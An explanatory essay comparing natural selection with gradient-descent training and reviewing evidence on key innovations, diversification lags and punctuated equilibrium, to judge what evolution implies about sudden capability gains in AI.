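# What key innovations in evolution imply about sudden capability gains in AI

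## How evolution and gradient training search

In evolutionary biology, a key innovation is a new trait that opens a new way of life to a lineage. Some of these traits appeared only after long delays, and rapid change followed. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken this history as evidence that AI systems will also gain abilities suddenly. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely natural selection resembles gradient descent, the method used to train the neural networks behind nearly all of today's AI systems. Both processes work through a long series of changes, without foresight.

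### Mutation, selection and chance

An organism's genotype is the genetic information it inherits, and its phenotype is the set of traits that this information helps produce. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) defines fitness as a single number that summarizes everything that determines an individual's reproductive success in a given environment.

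Mutations arise when a cell makes errors copying its DNA, such as a wrong letter, a missing or extra stretch, or sometimes a larger rearrangement. They occur regardless of whether they would help the organism. Selection then makes some variants more common, because individuals whose traits suit their surroundings leave more offspring on average.

"On average" matters here because chance alone also makes variants spread or vanish, which biologists call drift. In a standard model of a population of fixed size N (the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces as another dies), a new mutation with no effect on fitness takes over the whole population with probability 1/N, as Nichol and colleagues note. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage does better, but in a large population its chance is still only about 1 in 100. Otherwise it dies out, usually while it is still rare. Harmful mutations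 can also spread if the population is small. Among 100 individuals, a mutation with a 1 per cent disadvantage takes over about 0.6 per cent of the time, not far below the 1 per cent for a neutral one, but among 10,000 it practically never does.

Larger populations also produce more mutations. If a particular mutation arises in one of every ten million births, it appears about once every ten thousand generations in a population with a thousand births per generation, and about a hundred times per generation in a population with a billion.

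In sexual species, recombination shuffles the DNA of two parents, so two helpful mutations that arose in different individuals can end up in one descendant. With mutation alone, the second would have to arise among the descendants of the individual that had the first. Recombination also breaks up good combinations.

### Weights, loss and gradients

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models have billions of them. To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples, and adjust the weights to lower it.

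Gradient descent makes the adjustment by calculus. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Every weight then moves a small distance in its own downhill direction:

change in weight i = −α × (slope of the loss with respect to weight i)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, where each step makes a noisy estimate of the gradient from a random batch of examples instead of the full set.

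Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and its prediction is compared with the actual fragment. In reinforcement learning, which tends to come later, the model produces whole attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Chance matters again here because the model samples its attempts at random. If every attempt at a problem fails equally, the scores provide no basis for making one attempt more likely than another.

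The central difference between the two processes is that a mutation is a single blind change, which then spreads or disappears, while a gradient shows how to adjust every weight slightly, all at once, to lower the loss. Getting the same information by trial would require nudging each weight separately and measuring the result, billions of times for every step.

### The landscape and its flaw

In the 1930s, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright independently proposed picturing evolution as movement over a landscape, where each point is a possible organism and its height is that organism's fitness. Fisher drew a smooth hill over a space of traits, while Wright drew rugged peaks and valleys over a space of genotypes. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's history. When mutations are rare and selection is strong, nearly all members of a population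 share one genotype, so the population moves uphill like a single point, one mutation at a time, and can get stuck on a low peak. A neural network's loss landscape is the same picture upside down, in which each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the training error.

Genotype space has one dimension for every site that can vary, while people usually picture a landscape with only two horizontal dimensions. With L sites and two versions of each, there are 2^L genotypes, and each has L neighbours one mutation away. A genotype with a thousand such sites is therefore a peak only if all thousand single mutations make it worse.

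Intuition about loss landscapes can fail badly in high dimensions. As a toy example, suppose that at a point where the surface is level, it is equally likely to curve up or down along each dimension, independently. The chance that the point is a local minimum is one in four in two dimensions but about one in 10^30 in 100 dimensions, where nearly every such point has a way down. Real curvatures are not independent, so the figure isn't a realistic estimate, but it explains why we shouldn't assume by default that a large network will get stuck in a valley during training.

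Adding dimensions does not eliminate peaks, however. In the most rugged landscape possible, every genotype's fitness is drawn at random, and a genotype is fitter than all L of its neighbours with probability 1/(L + 1). The number of genotypes grows with L much faster than this probability falls, so with 20 sites there are still about 50,000 peaks among a million genotypes. Real landscapes fall between smooth and random, depending on how strongly each mutation's effect depends on which others are present, which is called epistasis.

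### Why a large random step rarely helps

Fisher used his smooth hill to calculate how often a random mutation helps. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives the modern form. An organism has n traits and sits at distance d from the optimum, the point where every trait has its ideal value. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction. If that direction makes an angle θ with the line to the optimum, the new squared distance is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ, so the mutation helps only when cos θ exceeds r/(2d).

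In two or three dimensions plenty of directions pass that test. In n dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any chosen line, and the typical size of cos θ is only 1/√n. For large n, the chance of improvement is therefore the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds x = r√n/(2d). Putting in numbers gives:

| Number of traits | Chance that a step of d/5 helps | Chance that a step of d/50 helps |
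|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 38% |
| 10,000 | below 1 in 10^22 | 16% |

On a round fitness hill with a thousand traits, a random mutation one-fifth as long as the distance to the optimum fails to improve fitness more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The gradient on the same hill points straight at the optimum however many traits there are, so a step of that length along it always helps.

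Fisher concluded that complex adaptation must proceed by small mutations. Hwang and colleagues recount that Motoo Kimura later pointed out that genetic drift is most likely to eliminate mutations of small effect, so those of intermediate size contribute most. Fisher's model also assumes a fixed optimum. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) let the optimum move gradually away and found that the sizes of the mutations that spread then depend heavily on how fast the environment changes.

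Random changes can improve a large pretrained model, which would not be expected if n were equal to its number of weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and tested the altered copies on reasoning tasks. The share of copies that beat the original rose with model size. Good solutions were extremely rare around untrained networks. Gan and Isola proposed that a large pretrained model has many specialists close to it in weight space, which would explain why generating thousands of random variants, keeping the best 50 and combining their answers by vote could rival standard reinforcement learning.

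The gains are real, but their explanation is in doubt. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced them, then froze every weight and added only a fixed random bias to the scores the model assigns to possible next fragments of text. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one 7-billion-weight model from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while adding noise to all the weights gave 74.7 per cent. Variety, selection and voting were therefore enough to produce the gains without changing the weights. Whatever the explanation, n still calls for caution, because Fisher's formula counts the independent traits on which success depends, and the billions of weights in a trained network may control far fewer of those.

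### When selection amounts to gradient descent

The table suggests that blind trial and gradient descent should behave more alike as steps shrink, since tiny mutations help nearly half the time. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved a version of this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021). Their procedure starts with a single network and repeatedly adds a small random number, of typical size σ, to each weight. It keeps any change that does not raise the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the rule is.

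As σ shrinks towards zero, the weights follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise. The noise cancels when averaged over many independent runs, leaving plain gradient descent. Under the strictest rule, which rejects every change that raises the loss, the weights still move down the gradient on average, but the length of each step no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

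In the strict case, selection rejects every mutation that goes uphill. Any smooth landscape looks like a tilted plane up close, so half of all tiny mutations go uphill and half go downhill. The downhill half that remains contains mutations in many directions, but their average points straight downhill.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on networks learning a sine curve. They averaged 1,000 runs of a network with 90 weights and 100 runs of one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. In both cases, the averaged weights were close to those from gradient descent. When mutations were somewhat too large, the networks could still learn, but they didn't follow the gradient's path. Very large mutations stopped the learning.

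The match applies only to direction, not to efficiency. Their formulas imply that under the strict rule, each trial moves the network 0.4σ downhill on average. For the larger network, the random sideways movement is about 61σ, roughly 150 times as far. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights.

The proof also doesn't need a population, so it describes a very simple kind of evolution. Theory for whole populations points the same way. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that selection shifts a population's average traits by the slope of fitness multiplied by a table of how much each trait varies and how much the traits vary together. *Geometric Learning Dynamics* (Vanchurin, 2025) derives the same equation from random jumps and selective acceptance. This table is a biological constraint, because a population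 cannot respond to a slope in a direction in which its members do not differ. Plain gradient descent has no such restriction, because it can change each weight even if no other value has been tried.

Engineers also train networks by deliberate mutation, using methods called evolution strategies. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that such methods converge to the gradient if the noise on each weight shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is now the number of weights. This proof of the correspondence again requires small steps, and the steps must be smaller in larger networks.

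The variant of evolution strategies that *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes for language models creates randomly altered copies of a model, scores them, and moves the original by a score-weighted average of the alterations. This can work even beyond the small-step regime. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) ran it with 30 copies at a time on a model with 7 billion weights. Partway through training, all 30 copies were routinely worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. All the copies lie at almost the same distance from the parent, so curvature damages them about equally, and the differences between their scores reflect the slope. The average adds the alterations of the better copies and subtracts those of the worse. When Dailey and colleagues used only the alteration from the best of each 30 copies, shrunk to the size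 of a normal update, training still progressed but more slowly.

No organism reproduces like that. Recombination comes closest because it can combine mutations from many individuals, but it cannot use a failed mutant to move offspring in the opposite direction. If every mutant in an ordinary lineage were worse than its parent, the lineage would stay where it was.

A trained network can evidently change a great deal with no visible effect, much as genomes accumulate neutral variation, differences that do not affect fitness when they arise. Dailey and colleagues estimate that their model in the same experiment moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement, and its performance survived. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes gradient descent as one long round of selection on the network's random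 starting weights, with no way to introduce fresh variation afterwards without disrupting what the network has learned. This description fits the way a network can lose an old task when it learns a new one, but given the experiment's result, it looks too strong as a general rule.

The comparison between evolution and training is well supported where changes have small effects and the landscape is smooth at that scale. It is weaker for large mutations, for recombining populations, and for changes to a network's architecture, which Whitelam and colleagues leave out. Genes also complicate it, because a one-letter mutation cannot be made half as big. Even where the comparison is well supported, if no single small change improves anything, the slope is zero and neither the gradient nor selection points to an improvement.

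### Three meanings of "sudden"

A capability jump is a rise in measured ability that is large relative to the preceding trend. This definition has no clear meaning without specifying the variable the trend is plotted against, and there are three usual choices.

A chart of ability against training steps follows one network as its weights change, which makes it the closest counterpart to a lineage evolving over generations. A chart of ability against model size compares separate networks, each trained from scratch. A chart of ability against calendar time mixes in everything that changed between releases, including size, data, training methods and the date a company chose to publish. An ability that built up smoothly over weeks of training can reach the public in a single day, while an abrupt rise within one training run may not show up on a chart of yearly progress. Researchers also dispute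 whether some reported jumps are real or result from how tests are scored.

Fossils have a similar problem, because a layer of rock can take thousands of years to form and mixes the remains of creatures that lived at different times. Suppose a lineage changed over 50,000 years and then stayed much the same for five million. The change would fill 1 per cent of the record and could easily look instantaneous. But 50,000 years is 50,000 generations for an animal that breeds once a year, and 2,500 for one with a 20-year generation. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage, if it escapes early loss, needs roughly 2,800 generations to spread through a population of a million. In 50,000 generations, seventeen such mutations could spread one after another.

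## Key innovations and whether they set off bursts of new species

Even with perfect dates, biologists would disagree about which traits are key innovations. Some count traits that opened a new way of life, and others count traits that made their lineage split into new species faster. A trait can do one without the other, and faster splitting has proved hard to demonstrate.

### Rival definitions

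The ornithologist Alden Miller introduced the term "key innovation" in 1949 for adjustments in body and physiology that are "essential to the origin of new major groups". That definition can be applied only in hindsight, since nobody can tell at the start that a group will become a major one. In 1995 the biologists Heard and Hauser offered a definition that is easier to test, in which a key innovation is a change in individual traits that causes the resulting clade to diversify faster. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Its diversification rate is the rate at which its lineages split into new species minus the rate at which they die out.

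Heard and Hauser suggested three ecological mechanisms by which a new trait could lead to more species. A trait may make individuals fitter, and so make their species less likely to go extinct. Latex and resin canals, which ooze a sticky fluid when an insect bites the plant, have evolved about 40 times, and plant groups with them hold more species than their closest relatives without them. A trait may also let a lineage into a niche with few competitors. The hypocone, an extra molar cusp, did this for early mammals by helping them grind tough plants. Or a trait may stop populations from interbreeding. In columbines, nectar sits at the end of a long spur that suits particular pollinators, so a change in the spur can isolate one population from another.

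In *Novel tests of the key innovation hypothesis*, Aryeh Miller and Stroud (2022) define a key innovation ecologically, as a unique feature that lets a lineage interact with its environment in a new way. They tested the idea on the sticky toepads of geckos and some other lizards, using habitat records and a family tree of 2,692 species. Lizard lineages moved into trees more than 100 times. Those without pads left the trees at a higher rate than those with pads, and padded lineages that lived elsewhere often moved into trees. But pads tended to evolve in lineages that already lived in trees, so at first they probably did more to keep lizards there than to get them there.

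Flamingos and anteaters have specializations that meet the ecological definition of a key innovation but not the diversification one. *Approaches to Macroevolution* cites both as impressive departures from their ancestors that never led to many species, and there are only six species of flamingo. Givnish (2015) notes that a move into a new way of life can even lower the diversification rate while still adding to the overall variety of life. A trait can also meet only the diversification definition. Nigro, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade*, count any trait that raises diversification, whether or not the animal's ecology shifts. By that standard, a nectar spur could qualify even if the plants go on living much as their ancestors did.

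### Counting species or counting origins

All 18 living species of penguin inherited diving for food from one ancestor, so they count as one piece of evidence about diving rather than 18 separate ones.

Treating related species as independent can greatly exaggerate the evidence that a trait affects speciation. Tyler and Younger (2022), in *Diving into a dead-end*, estimated recent speciation rates for 727 species of waterbird, 236 of which dive. The average was 0.598 for divers and 0.183 for the rest. Under an ordinary statistical test, which treats each species as independent, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 5 in a trillion. Under a test that allows for shared ancestry, it is 0.22, which is no real evidence of a difference. Diving evolved only about 14 times in these birds, and the divers cluster in a few branches of the tree. Tyler and Younger found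 no lineage that had given it up. Diving is a key innovation in the ecological sense because it gave birds access to food under water, but Tyler and Younger conclude that it did not promote speciation. They suggest that fish, marine mammals and reptiles had already taken part of the niche.

One remedy is to compare sister groups, the two clades that descend from a single split. They are equally old, so if one has the trait and the other lacks it, the difference in their species counts is one independent observation. *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* (Rabosky and Goldberg, 2015) traces the method to a 1988 study of plant-eating insects by Charles Mitter and colleagues. The plant-eaters had more species than their sister group in 11 of 13 pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, they would have more species in 11 or more pairs about 1.1 per cent of the time.

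A trait must have evolved at least six times to pass this simple test at the usual 5 per cent threshold, however important it was. Counting both directions, five pairs would all point the same way by chance one time in 16, which is too often to pass. Six would do so one time in 32, which is rare enough.

In such comparisons, clades with nectar spurs appear to diversify faster than their sister clades without spurs. This result is a correlation, and the method has biases. If lineages gain a trait more readily than they lose it, the trait will end up in many species without having caused any of them to form. Researchers can also pick the pairs that suit their hypothesis.

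Nigro and colleagues compared two closely matched groups of clams. Both feed by filtering water, live mostly in sediment, and have similar shells, gills and feet. Only the venus clams have siphons, snorkel-like tubes that let a clam feed while buried out of reach of many predators. Venus clams have 745 living species after about 170 million years, while the group without siphons has 397 after about 420 million. If each group had grown steadily from a single species, the net rates of species growth would be about 0.039 and 0.014 per million years.

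This large gap comes from a single comparison. Venus clams are the most species-rich family in a much larger clade with siphons, so the gap is partly a result of choosing them. They also probably inherited their siphons from older ancestors. Species counts alone can't separate the effect of siphons from that of other differences in the two groups' histories.

### Models that tie speciation to a trait

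Sister-group comparisons discard most of the information in a family tree. Since 2007 many researchers have instead used a model called BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction). It assigns each lineage one of two states, such as small or large, and gives each state its own rates of speciation, extinction and switching to the other state. Researchers then check whether the observed tree is much more probable when the two speciation rates can differ than when they must be equal.

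Rabosky and Goldberg tested whether body size is linked to speciation rate in living whales. They found that small species, defined as those below the median length of 3.52 metres, speciate significantly faster (p = 0.02). They then simulated 400 sets of characters on the same tree, none of which had any influence on speciation or extinction, and ran the test again. More than 77 per cent came out significant at the 5 per cent level, and 58 per cent at the 0.1 per cent level. On artificial trees in which every lineage had the same speciation rate, exactly 5 per cent came out significant at the 5 per cent level, which is the expected rate of false positives.

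Part of the trouble is that the test considers only whether speciation rates are all equal or depend on the trait being studied. Rates on real trees vary for many reasons, and the second option tends to fit better because it can account for some of that variation. LibreTexts' *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them* discusses an absurd case in which the length of a species' name appears to predict its speciation rate. It also argues that such results are not strictly false positives, because the equal-rates option really is wrong for these trees. That is fair, but rejecting equal rates doesn't show that the trait made them unequal. Rabosky and Goldberg also found false associations for traits that switched back and forth rapidly across the tree, which they could not fully explain.

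It is especially hard to test whether a trait caused a burst of new species if the trait evolved only once. Every descendant of the first feathered animal inherited its other features along with its feathers, so any later burst in that clade will correlate equally well with all of them. BiSSE gives no extra weight to repeated origins, so a single shift in speciation rate somewhere in the tree can produce a strong association with an unrelated trait.

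Newer models add a hidden trait that can also influence the rates, which makes the comparison fairer but solves only part of the problem. According to the textbook chapter *SSE methods*, a single change in a trait can still give substantial support to the idea that the trait drives diversification. The simulations in *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models* show that fossils help with estimating extinction but don't remove the spurious links.

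For the waterbirds, a hidden-trait model gave a different result. It sorted the species into a faster and a slower group. In the faster group, divers and non-divers had the same net diversification rate, 0.106. In the slower group, the rate was 0.005 for non-divers and −0.020 for divers. The negative rate means that diving species were going extinct faster than new ones were forming. About a third of all diving species were in the slower group, including 72 per cent of those that chase prey by paddling with their feet. Something other than diving evidently has a large effect on diversification, and diving may lower the rate when combined with it.

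A trait that varies by degree and has shifted many times offers better evidence. *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification* (Matte, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) used X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species, nearly all of them ants, to measure the cuticle, the hard outer layer. The cuticle made up 6.6 to 35 per cent of workers' body volume. Species whose workers had less cuticle for their size tended to belong to lineages that diversified faster. The average correlation was −0.34. It was significant with four of six methods of estimating diversification rates and nearly significant with the other two. Neither colony size nor worker size had a detectable link to diversification.

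The cuticle result is more persuasive than the other associations because several branches of the ant tree reduced their cuticle independently. The association is still modest, since a correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation. The six estimates also share much of the same data, so they are not six independent confirmations. A thinner cuticle is also an odd sort of innovation, because it reduces the material each worker needs, which may let ants live on food poorer in nitrogen and raise more workers.

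### Many histories behind one tree

All these methods use trees of living species, which omit lineages that died out without descendants. Louca and Pennell (2020) proved in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* that for any history of speciation and extinction, infinitely many others are equally likely to have produced the same tree. This makes it hard to tell from such a tree whether diversification sped up or slowed down.

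Let λ be the speciation rate, μ the extinction rate, and τ the time before the present. If the tree includes every living species, two histories are indistinguishable whenever they have the same speciation rate today and the same value, at every past moment, of

λ − μ + (1/λ)(dλ/dτ)

A speciation rate that was higher in the past can therefore mask a higher extinction rate. In the following example, history A has steady speciation and no extinction, while history B has constant extinction and slowing speciation. The expression equals 0.10 throughout both. All rates are per lineage per million years.

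| Million years ago | A: speciation | A: net growth | B: speciation | B: extinction | B: net growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.196 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| Today | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0 |

The clade is still growing as fast as ever in one history and has stalled in the other, and we couldn't tell which is right from any amount of data on living species. Louca and Pennell showed the same thing with a tree of 79,874 seed plant species. They found two histories that fit the tree equally well but had opposite trends over time.

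The proof assumes that all lineages alive at a given moment share the same rates, so it does not directly cover models in which rates depend on a trait. It does undermine claims that a whole clade went through a burst at a certain date, if the only evidence is a tree of its survivors. *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* (2026) proves that the rates can be recovered if one also knows how many speciation events along each branch are hidden because one of the two resulting lineages left no sampled descendants. Fossils are the obvious source of additional evidence, but they are scarce for many groups.

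### Why success can come long after the trait

If a trait triggered a burst by itself, diversification should speed up at or near the point where the trait arose, but often it doesn't. *Approaches to Macroevolution* uses the term "macroevolutionary lag" for the gap between a clade's origin and its diversification or rise to ecological dominance, and gives warm-bloodedness as an example of a trait whose advantages took a long time to appear.

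The order Hymenoptera (wasps, bees, ants and sawflies) has several such gaps. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera* (Blaimer, Santos and colleagues, 2023) tested four well-known traits using a dated tree of 765 species from 94 families. One is the parasitoid habit, in which a larva completes its growth by feeding on a single host. Another is the return to plant food by descendants of parasitoids, including bees that gather pollen and wasps whose larvae live in plant galls.

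| Trait | Estimated origin (million years ago) | Evidence on diversification |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitoid habit | 234 | No rise at its origin, possibly a slight fall |
| Wasp waist | 227 | Higher rates in waisted groups, but no clear rise at its origin |
| Stinger | 142 | Best model has no link to the stinger |
| Return to plant food | From about 105, several times | Several rises in or near these groups |

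Only the return to eating plants was clearly linked to faster diversification. Most bees, for instance, diversified at a net rate of 0.154 per million years, nearly three times the background rate of 0.055. Plant food alone cannot be the reason, because sawflies and their relatives, most of which never stopped eating plants, have about 7,900 described species, compared with 145,000 in the wasp-waisted group. Blaimer and colleagues suspect that descending from parasitoids helped. Parasitoids lay their eggs on or in a food supply, and their plant-eating descendants may have kept doing this with pollen and galls. If so, a trait with no immediate effect on diversification made a later one more useful.

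The tree covers only about half a per cent of described species. Blaimer and colleagues corrected for the missing species, but *Impact of Phylogenetic Tree Completeness and Mis-specification of Sampling Fractions* found that false positives become more common when a tree includes less than 60 per cent of the species. The pattern also has exceptions. Ants have many species without any detected rise in their diversification rate, and pollen wasps returned to feeding on plants but still have few species.

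Some lags probably occurred because the opportunity to diversify didn't exist yet. The parasitoid habit is about 234 million years old, but many of the insects that parasitoids now attack seem to have diversified only in the last 150 million years. Other lags may have occurred because the innovation still needed refinement. The rise in diversification among stinging wasps doesn't include some early branches that still lay eggs through the stinger, and the rise among bees doesn't include a family that collects pollen from only a few kinds of plant. Similarly, Blaimer and colleagues recount that winged insects diversified rapidly only after some of them evolved the ability to fold their wings back.

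Exponential growth can also create the appearance of a lag. At a constant net diversification rate of 0.055 per million years, a clade takes about 42 million years on average to grow from one species to ten, another 42 million to reach 100, and about 126 million in total to reach 1,000. A chart of its species count would look flat for a long time and then rise steeply, even though neither the organisms nor their rate of diversification had changed.

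### The role of ecological opportunity

Biologists use the term "ecological opportunity" for the available resources or habitats that a lineage could exploit. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have used the idea to explain when a single ancestor gives rise to many species with different ways of life (Stroud and Losos, 2016, *Ecological Opportunity and Adaptive Radiation*).

*The Impact of Organismal Innovation on Functional and Ecological Diversification* (Wainwright and Price, 2016) argues that an innovation's effects depend largely on opportunity, and may depend much less on how much it improves performance. Wainwright and Price examined five feeding innovations in the wrasses and parrotfishes, a family of about 600 mostly reef-dwelling species. Cleaner wrasses, for example, have a split lower lip that exposes their teeth and helps them pick parasites off other fish. All five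 innovations improved some aspect of feeding and changed what the fish ate.

Wainwright and Price then tested whether each innovation had changed how eight jaw features evolved, using measurements from 125 species. In more than half of the analyses, a model in which the innovation made no difference had substantial support. A change in the rate of evolution had substantial support only in the two largest groups. Both were groups of parrotfishes, one nested inside the other, so they are not independent cases. The smaller groups had too few species to rule out an effect. Because the study concerns jaw anatomy, it provides little evidence about how fast species form.

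Improvements can also close off opportunities. Wrasses and several other groups of fish have a second set of jaws in the throat, with the two lower bones fused. The fusion gives them a more powerful bite, which let them eat shellfish and tough plants, but it also narrowed the passage to the stomach. These lineages evolve into fish-eaters less often than their relatives do.

Natural selection favours a trait because it benefits the animals that have it, not because it might later lead to new species. Any burst of new species is therefore a side effect, and whether one follows depends heavily on which other species live nearby.

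### Three separate events

Accounts of key innovations tend to treat three events as one: a trait appears, performance improves, and the number of species grows. Wagner (2017) distinguishes the origin of a trait, usually by mutation, from its later success in an environment where it is useful. Even a successful trait may not increase the number of species, because it can spread through an entire species without causing a new one to form.

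Each event requires its own evidence. Fossils and family trees can help date the trait, and experiments on living animals can measure what it does, such as how firmly a toepad grips. Evidence for the third event comes from counts of species through time, which have the difficulties already described. Biologists can rarely watch the first two events happen, but they did when laboratory *E. coli* evolved the ability to use citrate.

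A key innovation may itself appear in several steps. Bird flight, which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr called a key innovation in 1963, relies on a larger cerebellum and a bony breastbone that arose millions of years apart.

A capability jump in AI is a rise in performance, so it shouldn't be compared with a burst of new species. Parasitoid wasps may have diversified tens of millions of years after their way of life first worked, and cleaner wrasses changed their diet without becoming a large group. We can't tell from the number of species in either group whether feeding improved in one step or many small ones. The pace of change within a lineage, including long stasis followed by a rapid shift, is more relevant to whether improvement was sudden.

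## Long stasis and sudden change in evolving lineages

Many fossil species look much the same through thick sequences of rock, and then a different form appears with no intermediates. Darwin attributed the missing intermediates to gaps in the fossil record, and most palaeontologists agreed with him for the next century. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972) that many of these abrupt changes are real.

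### What Eldredge and Gould proposed

They argued against a view they called phyletic gradualism, in which an entire population changes slowly and evenly, over most of its range, until it becomes a new species. A complete fossil record of such a change would be a long series of intermediate forms, each slightly different from the last.

Their alternative came from research on living species. Most biologists by then believed that a new species usually starts as a small, isolated population at the edge of its parent species' range. Eldredge and Gould reasoned that most of the change in its form happens early, while the population is still small and adapting to local conditions, and that it changes little afterward. The resulting pattern, which biologists now call punctuated equilibrium, is long periods of stasis (little or no net change) interrupted by brief episodes of rapid change when lineages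 split.

On this theory, someone digging at one site will rarely find the transition between species, because it happened elsewhere and involved few animals. The new species appears abruptly when it spreads into its ancestor's territory, so a sharp break in the fossils at one site marks the arrival of a species that had already evolved.

Eldredge and Gould admitted that there was little hard evidence for either view. One of their examples was the Jurassic oyster *Gryphaea*. A 1922 study had presented it as a classic lineage in which the shell gradually gained more whorls, but later work found that *Gryphaea* appeared abruptly and then showed no progressive change.

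### Three ideas that people confuse with it

Punctuated equilibrium does not require large single mutations. Some biologists in the early twentieth century, following Hugo de Vries, believed that species arose in leaps, but Eldredge and Gould noted that this belief had collapsed by the 1930s. In their account, natural selection adapts the isolated population to its surroundings. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes change in small steps from slow change, which are easy to confuse because both are called "gradual", but small steps can add up quickly.

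Adaptive radiation, in which one ancestor gives rise to many species with different ways of life, also involves rapid change. But it predicts that evolution will be fastest early in a clade's history and slow as species use up the available opportunities, whereas punctuated equilibrium predicts a burst at every split. Puttick (2018), in *Mixed evidence for early bursts of morphological evolution in extant clades*, notes that early bursts are common in the fossil record but that recent studies of living clades have found few. The clades' age may be part of the reason. Darwin's finches, a famous radiation, are about 2.3 million years old, while the groups in one large test averaged about 24 million, according to *From Dinosaurs to Modern Bird Diversity*.

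A change in the pace of evolution is not always punctuated equilibrium. Pennell, Harmon and Uyeda (2014), in *Is there room for punctuated equilibrium in macroevolution?*, criticize researchers for using the term for several separate questions, including whether change comes in pulses and whether it happens mainly when lineages split. A lineage can evolve faster at some times than at others without ever stopping, and it can change in pulses without splitting. In the strict sense, punctuated equilibrium requires stasis for most of a species' existence and a pulse of change at nearly every split. These patterns are also hard to tell apart in coarse data, where repeated bursts and pauses can average out to a steady trend and a modest rise in rate can look like a burst.

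### Trends, wandering and stasis in fossils

Palaeontologists used to classify series of fossils by eye, and could read the same series in opposite ways. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted statistical models instead, using 251 series from 53 lineages that included plankton, molluscs and mammals. Each series tracked one trait through between 6 and 114 samples. Hunt compared three models:

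- **Directional change:** The steps favour one direction, so the trait follows a trend.
- **Random walk:** Steps up and down are equally likely, so the trait wanders. Over a period 100 times as long, it typically ends up 10 times as far from its starting point.
- **Stasis:** The trait fluctuates around a fixed value, and its typical distance from that value does not grow with time.

A random walk was the best model for 49 per cent of the series, stasis for 46 per cent and directional change for only 5 per cent.

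The rarity of steady trends supports Eldredge and Gould, although Hunt points out that trends may be too brief to show up in most fossil samples. The random walks fit neither side's account well, because a trait that wanders is not in stasis but can easily end up close to where it began. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic measurement errors the size of the random steps is extremely difficult to estimate, so the method can understate or overstate directional change.

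A single fossil series may not show clearly whether a lineage changed suddenly or gradually. One team described the change in the number of body rings in the trilobite *Flexicalymene* as pulsed, and a later author cited the same data as an example of gradual change. Hunt's *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* compared models of the change and found 50.5 per cent of the support for a single abrupt shift between two periods of stasis, 37.5 per cent for a random walk and 11.9 per cent for a steady trend.

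Finer sampling can show that an apparently sudden change was gradual. Sediment in one ancient lake formed a countable layer every year, which let researchers use about 5,000 fossil sticklebacks to follow the fish at 250-year intervals as they lost their armour. Numerous tests had found no sign of selection. Hunt and co-workers then tried a model in which a population evolves towards a new optimum and slows down as it gets closer. The model received over 99 per cent of the support when compared with random drift, and it implied fitness differences of roughly 1 to 5 per cent or less. Hunt notes that at a coarser resolution the change would have looked like a punctuation between two samples.

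### The million-year wait

Living populations have plenty of heritable variation in most traits, and some evolve measurably within a few generations, so it is puzzling that so little of this change accumulates.

Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, compared changes in body size over very different spans of time on a single scale. Over intervals shorter than about a million years, the changes stayed within limits and did not grow with the length of the interval. Over intervals from one million to 360 million years, divergence grew with time. The best-fitting model combined small, bounded fluctuations with rare but substantial bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations are local adjustments within one broad way of life, and that the bursts are permanent moves to another.

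The million years are the typical wait before a burst, and the burst itself may be much shorter. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade later argued that the large differences between living groups could have arisen right after their ancestors separated and then lasted for millions of years. That is possible, but such bursts must still be rare, because if they followed most separations, many recently separated groups would already differ greatly.

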